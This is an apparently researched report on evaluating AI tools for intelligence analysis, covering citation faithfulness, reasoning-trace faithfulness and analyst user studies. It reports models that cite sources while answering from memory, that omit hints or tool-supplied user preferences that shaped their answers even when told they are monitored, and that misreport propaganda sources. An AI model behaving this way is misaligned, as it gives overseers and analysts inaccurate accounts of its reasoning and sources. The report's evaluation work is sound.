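Many analysts' tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Evaluators want to know whether the model took a statement from the cited document or from what it learned in training. Deletion works less well for checking citations, because the model may answer from its training when the document is removed.

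Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a single fact in the retrieved documents to test whether the model had used them. When a date appeared in both the documents and the model's answer, the researchers replaced it with a false one throughout the documents, including the titles, and asked the question again. The model had used the documents if it now gave the false date, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. The researchers discarded cases in which it gave both dates or neither.

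They ran the test on six small models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the model's memory. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, so readers could tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had one. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that about one in seven citations is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training models with rewards for correct answers did not lower that rate.

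The size of the change affects the result. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, one model answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An absurd date seems to make the model answer from memory, so the test itself probably causes some of the failures it counts. Small, believable changes give a fairer estimate of how often the model fails.

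In about a quarter of cases, the 15-billion-parameter model gave the document's date, added the date it had learned in training, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. The researchers had not planned for this kind of response. Analysts would want it, and evaluators should count it separately from responses that ignore the document without comment.

When the cited document supports the sentence, it usually matters little whether the model used the document or its memory, because the two agree. They disagree when something has changed since the model's training, such as the commander of a garrison, and analysts are often looking for recent changes.

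### Predicting the next output

A faithful explanation should help people predict how the tool will behave. Evaluators show all participants the same cases and outputs, but give only half the participants the explanation. Everyone then predicts how the output will change if a detail of the case changes. The evaluators run the edited cases and compare the two groups' accuracy. For Tool B, people who saw the highlighted threat would expect the score to fall if the threat were removed, and would probably predict less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

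*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this test in which AI models make the predictions. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short program's output in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called two of its inputs "max" and "min", although it could produce numbers larger than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. One would predict this drop from an explanation that the names caused the error.

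The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the specific, confident predictions in the explanations were often wrong. The predictors were all AI models, so the result may not hold for people. If it does, a trial on students could make an explanation look helpful when it would mislead experienced analysts.

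### Opening the cited source

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in research reports by 14 models in three stages: whether the link opened, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

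An analyst who clicks on a link and glances at the page will therefore nearly always find it reassuring. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring was strict. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, possibly including some it was not meant to cover. An AI judge did the scoring and marked uncertain cases as failures. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which support ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. An agency would learn more by checking 200 of its own tool's citations than by choosing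 among these figures.

A support check can't replace the changed-fact test. Abbas and colleagues found that automated support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with what it has already written. That can't be the whole reason, because the edited documents no longer contained the remembered dates, and a careful human reader would have noticed. The checkers may have been poor at comparing dates. In ordinary use, however, the documents haven't been edited, so even a perfect checker will approve a claim the model took from memory if the document supports it.

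### Correct labels and the codebook's rules

Conflict researchers need to know whether a model applies their codebook or merely recognises familiar words. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a codebook that has 15 categories for what one political actor does to another. The correct label is "threaten" if an activist announces a hunger strike, "protest" if the activist carries it out, and "yield" if the activist ends it after negotiations. A model that reacts only to the words "hunger strike" will give all three the same label and get at least two wrong.

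Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average F1 of 45.7 when given only the category names. Their average rose to 63.3 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases, which looks like good evidence that the models were following the rules.

The researchers then reversed the order of the codebook's entries but kept their wording the same. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the labels changed, or about 66 per model. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the changes that corrected errors roughly balanced those that introduced them. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes, even though they would have altered the data for a researcher using the labels to study particular events.

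In a further experiment, the researchers gave each definition the name of another category, so that the definition of a protest, for instance, was called "mobilize". The F1 fell to 8.1. This result is harder to interpret because the prompts still used some of the original names elsewhere, so the models may have been reacting to contradictory instructions.

Larger models may be more consistent, and nobody gave human coders the same reordered codebook. But the test is easy to run on any tool. A team can code each report with the codebook in three different orders and have a person review the reports whose labels change.

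An older system with more visible rules scored much higher, with an F1 of 82.4. It uses a language model to compare each report with statements that experts wrote from the codebook, then a fixed decision tree to determine whether an action happened, was promised or ended. The language model makes the system only partly interpretable by design, but a coder can read the tree and see why an announced strike counts as a threat.

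### What reasoning models disclose

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers test whether those steps are complete by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and a complete account would mention the hint.

Anthropic's researchers used this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young also ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

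Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which had a disclosure rate of 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge that read the reasoning used a broader definition of disclosure, and the model may have been updated between the studies. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as much as on the model, so an agency shouldn't compare two products using figures from different studies.

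The differences between hints are more useful.

| What the hint said | Share of influenced answers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

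Analysts routinely supply the two hints with the lowest rates. They continue a conversation in which the model has already given a view, or they mention what the head of section thinks.

If a tool shows only the model's final answer, the analyst misses most disclosures of the hint. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of traces and no answers.

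Retrieved material is a greater problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, then asked for a view on matters like a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. When answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer if the evidence came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A tool that searches a unit's emails could therefore pick up the unit's favoured theory and repeat it without any sign of that influence in its reasoning.

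Even with a complete trace, it can be hard to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model looked for its own mistakes read almost identically, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but far from perfectly, and nobody has shown that analysts would do better.

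*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that the written steps may also contain errors that the model corrects without showing the correction. An analyst who finds such an error might reject an answer that is right.

In counter-extremism work, a model may misreport material that its training opposes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would report such sources accurately when asked to. In 96.7% of its reasoning traces on safety and social topics, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation before giving an inaccurate account of it. The reasoning was open about this, but it looked responsible, so a reader who didn't know that the task was to report the source accurately could have missed the failure. GPT-4o more often changed the content without mentioning it in its reasoning. These models are no longer current, but an analyst who needs to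 know what a propaganda leaflet says should test newer ones for the same problem.

Some researchers think the hint tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider the evidence for option C, and that evidence might then lead it to the answer. The stated steps would be accurate but incomplete. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but the incomplete steps still don't help an analyst who needs to know that the model started from the head of section's opinion.

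Evaluators can test whether a step in the model's reasoning matters by inserting an error into it and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't depend on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and finds that the role of the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task, so testing a model on easy questions may reveal little about its reasoning on hard ones.

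### Unreliable sources and missing answers

A model can use a document and cite it correctly, yet still repeat false information from it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, point out that standard retrieval selects documents by relevance to the question and ignores the reliability of their sources. A report fabricated to answer the exact question an analyst is likely to ask would rank very high.

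*Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a Laboratory for Analytic Sciences project on retrieval tools for intelligence work, separates uncertainty about the origin and reliability of retrieved documents from uncertainty about the model's synthesis of them. Current tools often assess and communicate both poorly. An analyst who sees "70% confident" can't tell whether the informant is unreliable or the model may have misread a good report. In the first case the analyst should look for another source, and in the second they should open the document.

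Evaluators can test the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For sources, they can attribute the same report first to an informant with a good record and then to a known fabricator, and check whether the tool's stated confidence falls. They can also add three newspaper articles that repeat one original report. Confidence should hardly rise, because the articles add no independent evidence.

To test the synthesis, evaluators can remove the only document that contains the answer. The tool should then say that it can't answer, but retrieved text can make this less likely even when the text is useless. According to the LessWrong post *Pre ingestion an overlooked source of rag hallucinations*, Google researchers found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of uncertain questions without retrieval and only 18.6% with it. That model dates from 2024, and an agency would need to repeat the test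 on its own model.

### Inspecting a model's internals

Researchers can also study the model's computation directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They look for internal signals that correspond to concepts, change them, and see whether the output changes. This gives them evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, treats it as one method among several, and lists false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks.

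Results so far are weak for explaining individual outputs. Karvonen and colleagues gave their AI predictors three tools that read a model's internal signals, and none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant detail in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but one of them explicitly identified the detail as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. Similar tools have clearly helped when researchers deliberately trained a model to hide an unusual behaviour. An agency might therefore get more from them when checking a downloaded model for tampering than when trying to find out why it flagged a particular post.

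Abbas and colleagues tried a simpler method, comparing the probability the model assigned to a disputed date with and without the documents. Given one claim from memory and one from a document, the method correctly identified which was which about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They consider that too inaccurate to act on. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which suppliers of commercial models don't always provide.

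### When an unfaithful argument is still useful

Analysts don't always need to know how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model links two shell companies to the same owner and cites three entries in a company register. If the analyst checks the entries and they show the same owner, the link is real, even if the model generated it before finding any evidence for it. Agencies treat human analysts similarly. Their raters grade the written argument, and nobody tests whether the analyst actually reached the conclusion that way.

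Young cites researchers who argue that written reasoning may reveal a good deal about a model's behaviour even when it doesn't match the model's computation. An analyst learns something useful if a trace mentions that the head of section favours one theory, but can't conclude from its omission that this preference had no influence on the answer.

This defence depends on the analyst being able to check every step that matters. An analyst can easily check who owns a company, but not whether unpaid soldiers will mutiny. Checking each step also doesn't reveal evidence the argument leaves out. If three of a model's 12 reports contradict its conclusion, it can cite five of the other nine accurately and still mislead the analyst. A colleague who searched all 12 reports for contrary evidence would find the omission, but the search would use up some of the time the tool saves.

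A sound argument in one case also does not show how the tool will behave in the next. Tool B could write a convincing paragraph about the threat in every message it flags, and each paragraph might pass a check because the threats are real. The analysts would never learn that the tool gives lower scores to equally threatening messages without the greeting, because those messages would not reach them.

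## Watching analysts use the tool on realistic cases

Evaluators can learn how analysts use a model's explanations by giving analysts realistic work and recording what they do, say and look at. Testing the explanations alone doesn't show this. Analysts may ignore an explanation, check it against the case file, or accept the model's answer before reading the explanation.

### What each method records

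| Method | What evaluators record | What they can learn | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field observation | Notes on how analysts work in their usual setting | Where the tool fits into the work or interrupts it | Reasons that analysts keep to themselves |
| Thinking aloud | A running commentary by the analyst | Which information the analyst uses, and when | Habits too quick or familiar to put into words |
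| Eye-tracking | Where on the screen the eyes rest, and for how long | Which parts of the display analysts look at or skip | Whether they understood or believed what they saw |
| Click logs | Windows opened, items selected, times | How often analysts use each function | What they did while a window was open |
| Acceptance questionnaires | Ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use | Whether analysts expect to use the tool | Whether their work improved |

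Evaluators can use all five methods without knowing the right answer, so the methods suit cases where the truth is secret or still unknown. For the same reason, they can't show whether analysts judged correctly. Combining the methods helps fill some gaps. If an analyst stares at a score for ten seconds, their commentary might reveal whether they found it convincing or baffling, which an eye-tracker can't show.

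### An expert thinks aloud about Niger

In *Role of Automated Open Source Systems in the Intelligence Analysis*, Thomas, Damera and Haselkorn (2010) recorded two hours of work by Daniel Chirot, a professor who had studied the Sahel for 40 years and lived in Niger for two. They asked him why the uranium-mining north of Niger was unstable, what events would show where the region was heading, and whether things were likely to get better or worse. Chirot worked in his home study with his own books, the internet and two products from a commercial monitoring service: a spreadsheet summarising 103 documents, and a white paper by one of the company's general analysts.

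The researchers divided his commentary into 1,227 short segments. A CIA officer and a usability specialist labelled each segment as recalling facts, taking in new material, making a judgement, telling a story or organising the search. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70.

Chirot's picture of the situation came mostly from memory. At most a third came from the material in front of him, and probably far less, since he may already have known much of what he read. The monitoring service had sorted its documents into categories such as "Political Turmoil" to help readers assess instability quickly, but he ignored the categories. He mentioned all 12 standard indicators of instability on the researchers' list, including poverty and rough terrain, but treated them as fixed features of the country. To predict change, he looked for signs that the government was trying to treat its minorities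 fairly. He counted the expulsion of Doctors Without Borders as a bad sign and the release of a jailed reporter as a good one.

A click log would have shown that Chirot opened the spreadsheet, but not that its categories were useless to him. The commentary also showed that when he noticed an omission in the white paper, he recalled the missing facts and added them to his analysis, a benefit that few questionnaires would cover.

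The study observed only one expert, using products from 2008, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that a novice would have relied on the material much more. They also couldn't always tell whether Chirot was reasoning or entertaining his observers, for instance when he told stories about meeting Tuaregs in the desert. They did not compare his forecast with later events, so the study doesn't show whether he was right to ignore the categories.

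### What investigators ask for

Developers can also ask future users what they want before building a tool. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 investigators at a British law enforcement agency about a planned AI system. The agency did not allow recordings, so two researchers worked from notes and extracted 827 separate requirements. Their agreement was moderate for the first three interviews (kappas of 0.42 to 0.52) and higher for the rest (0.62 to 0.86).

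Investigators wanted a short report on why the tool reached each result, and one thought a confidence score would increase their trust. One would accept a slower tool if it was more accurate. Another had never seen an automated tool as effective as manual work. Two said ease of use mattered most, and several insisted that a person should check the output.

These answers are useful for design, but they record what people want, not how well they perform. One investigator expected justifications to build trust, but trust helps only when the tool is right. Nowack and colleagues also rely on investigators to identify and correct biased output. This may work, but the interviews provide no evidence of how often investigators would notice the bias.

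### The LATIS tool

The Serious Crime Analysis Section of the UK's National Crime Agency looks for sexual offences by strangers that the same person may have committed. Its database holds about 37,000 cases. An analyst starts with one crime, the index offence, lists behaviour that the offender might repeat, and searches for other crimes with the same behaviour. The behaviour must also be distinctive, because behaviour common to most offenders is no reason to link two crimes.

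University researchers developed LATIS with the agency to help with this search. It ranks other crimes by the estimated probability that the same person committed them and the index offence. Beside each probability, coloured cells show how much each of five features contributed to it:

- similarity of the offender's behaviour, or modus operandi (MO)
- distance between the places
- time between the offences
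- difference in the time of day
- difference in the victims' ages

Analysts can compare selected crimes on a radar plot, a chart with one spoke for each feature. They can also open a behavioural matrix, a table showing which recorded behaviours the crimes share. The matrix does not use the model's predictions and resembles the tables analysts already made by hand.

In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested LATIS with six volunteers from the section, three of them senior analysts. Each session used a different real crime series that the analysts did not know, and the tool displayed the 20 highest-ranked crimes. Four analysts completed three sessions each and two completed two each, for a total of 16. Sessions typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes.

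The analysts worked at their own secure site with their usual databases, so the conditions were far more realistic than in most published studies. However, they kept their chins on a rest for the eye-tracker while two researchers in the room took notes, which may have made them more careful than usual. The software logged their use of the matrix, and they filled in three questionnaires after every session.

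### What the analysts looked at

The analysts looked most often at the case reference number, which they used to find the crime in other systems. They looked next most often at distance and MO similarity, and less at the other three features. Partway down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at the distance and MO columns.

Woodhams and colleagues note that distance and MO similarity also contribute most to the model's scores, and conclude that LATIS shows analysts the factors that matter to their decisions. However, the display uses stronger colours for larger contributions, and one analyst said the colours drew attention to key information. The analysts may have looked at those cells because of the colours, or because they already used both features in their work. The eye-tracker recorded only the LATIS screen. The analysts also spent time reading about the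 crimes elsewhere, and may have made their decisions then.

### What the analysts opened

The six analysts opened the behavioural matrix 279 times, 260 of them with a single crime selected for comparison with the index offence. They opened it at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. The researchers interpret this as frequent checking of the AI's suggestions, but use of the matrix varied widely between analysts. The table shows how many times each analyst opened it, with the total minutes it stayed open in brackets.

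| Analyst | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 (6) | 24 (17) | 29 (21) |
| P2 | 19 (8) | 22 (7) | 20 (4) |
| P3 | 29 (78) | 22 (60) | 22 (89) |
| P4 | 4 (47) | 1 (0.3) | 1 (0.2) |
| P5 | 9 (7) | 11 (8) | absent |
| P6 | 38 (129) | 18 (72) | absent |

P4 opened the matrix only once in each of the last two sessions, for 19 and 11 seconds. The log can't show whether P4 trusted the scores, preferred the case files or disliked the table. P6's matrix was open for 129 minutes in the first session, longer than most sessions lasted, so an open window doesn't mean anyone was reading it.

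The average opening of the matrix lasted 2.5 minutes in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers attribute this decline partly to growing familiarity with the tool. But P6, who kept the matrix open for long periods, missed the third session. Among the four analysts who completed all three sessions, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2, then rose to 1.6.

The matrix is also a less independent check than it seems, because it displays recorded behaviour and the researchers trained LATIS's models partly on behaviour recorded in the section's database. A crime that ranks high for MO similarity will therefore tend to share many behaviours with the index offence in the matrix, and a recording error could affect both the ranking and the matrix. The matrix is still useful because the analyst can see exactly which behaviours match and judge whether they are distinctive.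 But reading the original case file is a better check, and the attention to reference numbers suggests that the analysts did this too.

### How the analysts rated LATIS

The analysts gave their highest ratings to ease of use and ease of learning. Their opinions on usefulness were mixed, and they disagreed most about points such as whether the tool made them more productive. Someone can find a tool easy to use but not helpful, so an agency should look at the two ratings separately.

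Scores on the usability questionnaire rose from one session to the next although the tool stayed the same. The researchers again suggest that familiarity explains the rise, which is likely. But the first case was also the most complex, and two analysts missed the third session, which alone could have changed the average.

Analysts made few written or spoken comments. Three wanted to hide matrix columns that did not interest them, and one wanted to mark crimes already considered. According to the paper, analysts described the matrix as essential for validating possible links, but its tally of comments lists only one analyst who used it to support decisions.

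### A faulty chart and a guaranteed link

The analysts noticed that the radar plot showed incorrect data. Woodhams and colleagues confirmed the fault and discarded all the results for that chart. This is encouraging evidence about expert review, because nobody had planted the error or asked the analysts to look for one.

However, the paper doesn't report how many analysts noticed the error, how long it took them, or whether anyone had relied on the chart first. The error may also have been easy to spot, because the ranked list showed the same five features on the same screen. A wrong probability would have been harder to spot, since the analysts had no second probability to compare it with.

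The fault mattered because the radar plot was supposed to show how distinctive each value was relative to the whole database. The matrix shows only whether a behaviour is present. Without a reliable plot, the analysts had to rely more on their own experience to judge whether a match was unusual. Their overall ratings were still positive, so good ratings don't guarantee that every part of a display is correct.

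The researchers also chose the three series so that every top-20 list contained at least one crime that was truly linked to the index offence. They did not tell the analysts or the colleagues who ran the sessions. A ranked list always has a top entry, even when the offender committed no other crime in the database. The study therefore didn't test whether analysts would reject all 20 crimes in that situation. An analyst who always accepted the most plausible match could have been right in every session.

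This choice also meant the analysts saw the model only on cases where it had worked. The algorithm seems strong, since 95 of the 100 pairs of crimes it ranked highest were truly linked, according to the University of Leicester's *tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage*. But those are the pairs it was most confident about, and a few long series could account for most of them, since one series of 15 offences contains 105 pairs. The figure doesn't show how often the top 20 for an ordinary index offence will include a true link.

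Woodhams and colleagues also cite *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) for a check that found no evidence of demographic bias in the training data. This check and the 95% figure concern the model and its data, not the analysts' decisions.

Woodhams and colleagues did not report whether analysts found the linked crimes, or whether LATIS made their decisions more accurate. The team knew of at least one true link in each list, so it could have counted how often analysts identified those links. Even if analysts had identified all of them, this would not have shown that LATIS helped, because they might have found the same crimes without it.

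### How CISpaces builds hypotheses

LATIS finds candidates for an analyst to assess, whereas CISpaces helps the analyst work out which explanations fit the evidence. Toniolo and colleagues demonstrate CISpaces on a case set in an invented city, Kish, where people fall ill around the time of an explosion at a water-pumping station.

The analyst puts statements into a diagram and connects them with links that mean "supports" or "conflicts with". A supporting link can follow a standard pattern of argument. For example, the analyst might infer from a laboratory report that the water probably contains toxic bacteria. The software then offers critical questions about that pattern, such as whether the laboratory is a credible expert. If the analyst selects this question, the software adds the objection that the laboratory is not a credible expert. The conclusion remains unsupported until the analyst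 supplies evidence of the laboratory's expertise.

Next, the software works out which arguments can be accepted together. None of them may attack another, and any outside argument that attacks one of them must itself be attacked by an argument in the set. The software finds the sets to which no further arguments can be added, and presents each set's conclusions as a hypothesis. In Kish, a reaction between bacteria and chlorine may have released gas that exploded, or somebody may have planted a bomb. The analyst has marked these as conflicting causes, so they belong to different hypotheses.

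CISpaces also records where each piece of information came from, who handled it and when. One hypothesis depends on a claim that the emergency services were using local water, which could explain the illness. The record shows that this claim came from a year-old crisis report. Once the analyst adds that objection, the software rejects the claim and removes the hypothesis. The gas explosion is still possible, but without an explanation of why people are ill.

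CISpaces is interpretable by design because it computes the hypotheses from the diagram that the analyst sees. The critical questions may prompt an analyst to consider another cause, but the software can evaluate only the arguments that someone has entered.

### Six analysts and a ten-minute video

Toniolo and colleagues evaluated CISpaces with six intelligence analysts from Britain and the United States. The analysts watched a ten-minute video demonstration rather than using the tool themselves, then answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open-ended questions.

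The questionnaire was based on the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In the model, people's intention to use a system depends on how useful and easy to use they expect it to be, and that intention predicts actual use. Later versions add influences such as how relevant the system is to the person's job.

The analysts generally agreed that CISpaces would be useful and that they would use it if they had access. They liked seeing rival hypotheses side by side and being able to follow a colleague's reasoning. They were less sure that it would be easy to use. One expected that drawing the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold", and another thought the tool might be better for training analysts.

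Some of the questions made it easy to agree. For example, even a sceptic could accept the statement that CISpaces "may improve the robustness of analyses". A harder test would have been to ask analysts to name a recent case in which the tool would have changed their conclusion.

The researchers also used statistics to estimate how seven factors, such as ease of use and experience, influenced one another. Six people are far too few for this, and the comments and simple ratings are better evidence. The results suggested that analysts who thought CISpaces easier to use, or expected it to improve their analysis more, found it less useful. Toniolo and colleagues attribute these odd results to the small sample and treat them as tentative. They also reversed the scoring of three items that did not fit the model, including one on whether analysts could do their job with CISpaces after some training.

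Three of the paper's seven authors worked on the CISpaces software, and the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry sponsored the research. The authors conclude that the drawbacks come from the interface and the lack of connections to other systems, not from the AI methods. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint about time, because the method requires someone to enter arguments one by one. An independent evaluator might have counted that time as a drawback of the method.

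The LATIS study has a similar weakness. Its authors include some of the tool's developers and two National Crime Agency staff, the agency helped to fund it, and the section's managers reviewed the findings. Developers are hard to exclude from such studies because they know the tool and may already have the necessary clearance. But an outside team with the same clearance could write the questions and analyse the answers.

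Analysts who had only watched CISpaces were more positive about its usefulness than its ease of use, while those who had worked with LATIS did the reverse. Analysts may expect a tool to be more useful than they find it to be once they use it. Similarly, the AI researchers who rated explanations of abusive language became less enthusiastic once they had seen real examples. But the tools and questionnaires were different, so the difference in ratings may mean little.

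### From liking a tool to being helped by it

Analysts' approval deserves some weight because they know their work and probably won't use a tool they dislike, however accurate it is. If working analysts spend an hour or more with a tool and keep returning to its evidence, they probably see some value in it.

An explanation improves a decision only if the analyst looks at it, understands it, and reaches a better judgement because of it. Eye-tracking can confirm that the analyst looked, and thinking aloud may reveal what they understood and whether the explanation changed their mind. To find out whether the change was an improvement, evaluators have to compare the analyst's judgement with the correct answer.

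Suppose LATIS gives a 0.9 probability of a link to a crime that a different man committed. Two analysts look at the bright MO cell, open the matrix once, and later rate the tool six out of seven for usefulness. One realises that the matching behaviours are common to most offences of this type and rejects the link. The other takes the same matches as confirmation and reports the link to detectives. Their gaze, clicks and ratings are identical, so an evaluator couldn't tell from these measures which analyst caught the tool's mistake.

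The same difficulty applies to the finding that analysts used the AI's predictions selectively, which Woodhams and colleagues call partial trust. Selective use is good if analysts accept the true links and reject the false ones. If they mainly accept links that fit their first impression, the tool may only make them more confident.

LATIS could also be useful without improving accuracy, by reducing manual work and limiting analysts' exposure to disturbing material, as its developers intend. Evaluators could measure both by counting the hours spent and the case files opened with and without the tool. The study had no sessions without LATIS, so it can't show whether LATIS does either. But analysts learned the tool quickly and most of them regularly consulted the matrix, which is a good reason to run a controlled trial. The same three solved series could be reused with analysts who haven't seen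 them, as long as some of the lists contain no true link.

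## Measuring whether analysts do better with the tool

A controlled trial of LATIS would compare the true and false links reported by analysts who have the tool and by analysts who don't. Evaluators should also score the list of links the tool produces without an analyst, because they need all three results (analyst alone, AI alone, and analyst with AI) to see what the analyst contributes.

### Analyst alone, AI alone, and both together

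*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews, and in another they identified birds in pictures.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

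On the birds, people with AI did better than either did alone, which is called complementarity. On the reviews, AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than people using it. If researchers had compared only people with and without AI, they would have recommended the combination for both tasks, and more strongly for the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That fits both results, although the experiment didn't test it.

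An agency may want an analyst to decide even if the AI scores higher, because the law requires it or because the score leaves out something important. In that case, comparing analysts with and without the tool is the right way to decide whether to buy it. The agency can still use the AI-alone score to see whether the analysts' review makes the output more or less accurate, and whether their time would be better spent elsewhere. This is usually the easiest of the three scores to get, since the tool can run through the test cases overnight.

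Some tools only rank or highlight material, so evaluators have to decide what counts as the AI's own answer. With LATIS, they could treat every crime above a chosen probability as a reported link.

### Deriving a measure from what an error costs

Evaluators also need to decide what to score. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND report for the US defence department, advises agencies to choose the measure before anyone builds the system. Ideally, evaluators would measure each error's effect on national security, but that is rarely possible, so the report considers only the effect on the next step in the work. The report distinguishes tools that direct analysts' attention, tools that direct collection (for example, where to point a camera), tools that transform material without supervision, and tools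 that assess the intelligence process itself.

When a tool directs attention, a false flag wastes the time an analyst spends looking at it. The loss from a missed item is much harder to estimate, because nobody can say how much one unread report would have changed a decision. Ish and colleagues calculate how many useful items an analyst will find in the time available, rather than adding the two losses together.

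In their invented example, 10,000 images arrive each day, ten of them useful, and the analyst has time to look at 100. An analyst who picks images at random would find, on average, one useful image every ten days. The table shows what happens with two tools.

| | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Useful images found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 3 |
| System 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | 1 |

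System 2 is more accurate but finds a third as many useful images, because accuracy here depends almost entirely on rejecting useless ones.

Which tool is better can also depend on how much time the analyst has. Suppose a third system has a recall of 30% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags about 13 images, 3 of them useful. An analyst with time to check 20 images would find all 3 useful images with this system, but on average less than 1 with System 1. With time for 200, the analyst would find about 3 with the third system and 6 with System 1. A trial that gives analysts more or less time than they have at work may therefore lead to the wrong choice of tool.

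This method doesn't apply to tools that draft assessments. For those, Ish and colleagues suggest using the standards that agencies already apply to human analysts, but those standards can give more credit for presentation than for accuracy.

They also warn against treating human-level performance as a sufficient test. An AI system may make as many errors as an analyst but on different cases, including the ones that matter most. It may also check more cases than people do. If an agency's staff check a sample of reports for objectivity and an AI system checks all of them, the same rate of false alarms will lead to many more authors being wrongly criticised.

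### Assignment, order, time and scoring

If analysts choose whether to use the tool, the most enthusiastic will probably volunteer, and evaluators won't be able to separate the volunteers' ability from the tool's effect. Random assignment prevents this, although in a small trial most of the best analysts may still end up in one group by chance. Evaluators can reduce that risk by pairing analysts with similar experience and tossing a coin to decide which of the two gets the tool.

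Alternatively, each analyst can work on one case with the tool and a different case without it. This accounts for differences in ability between analysts, but they also improve with practice and get tired. Evaluators can balance these effects by varying whether analysts use the tool on their first or second case.

| Group | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case A with the tool | Case B without |
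| 2 | Case A without | Case B with the tool |
| 3 | Case B with the tool | Case A without |
| 4 | Case B without | Case A with the tool |

Practice, tiredness and case difficulty affect both conditions equally if the groups are the same size. In the LATIS sessions, by contrast, the first case was also the most complex. The rotation can't remove every order effect, since analysts who use the tool in the morning may imitate its approach in the afternoon.

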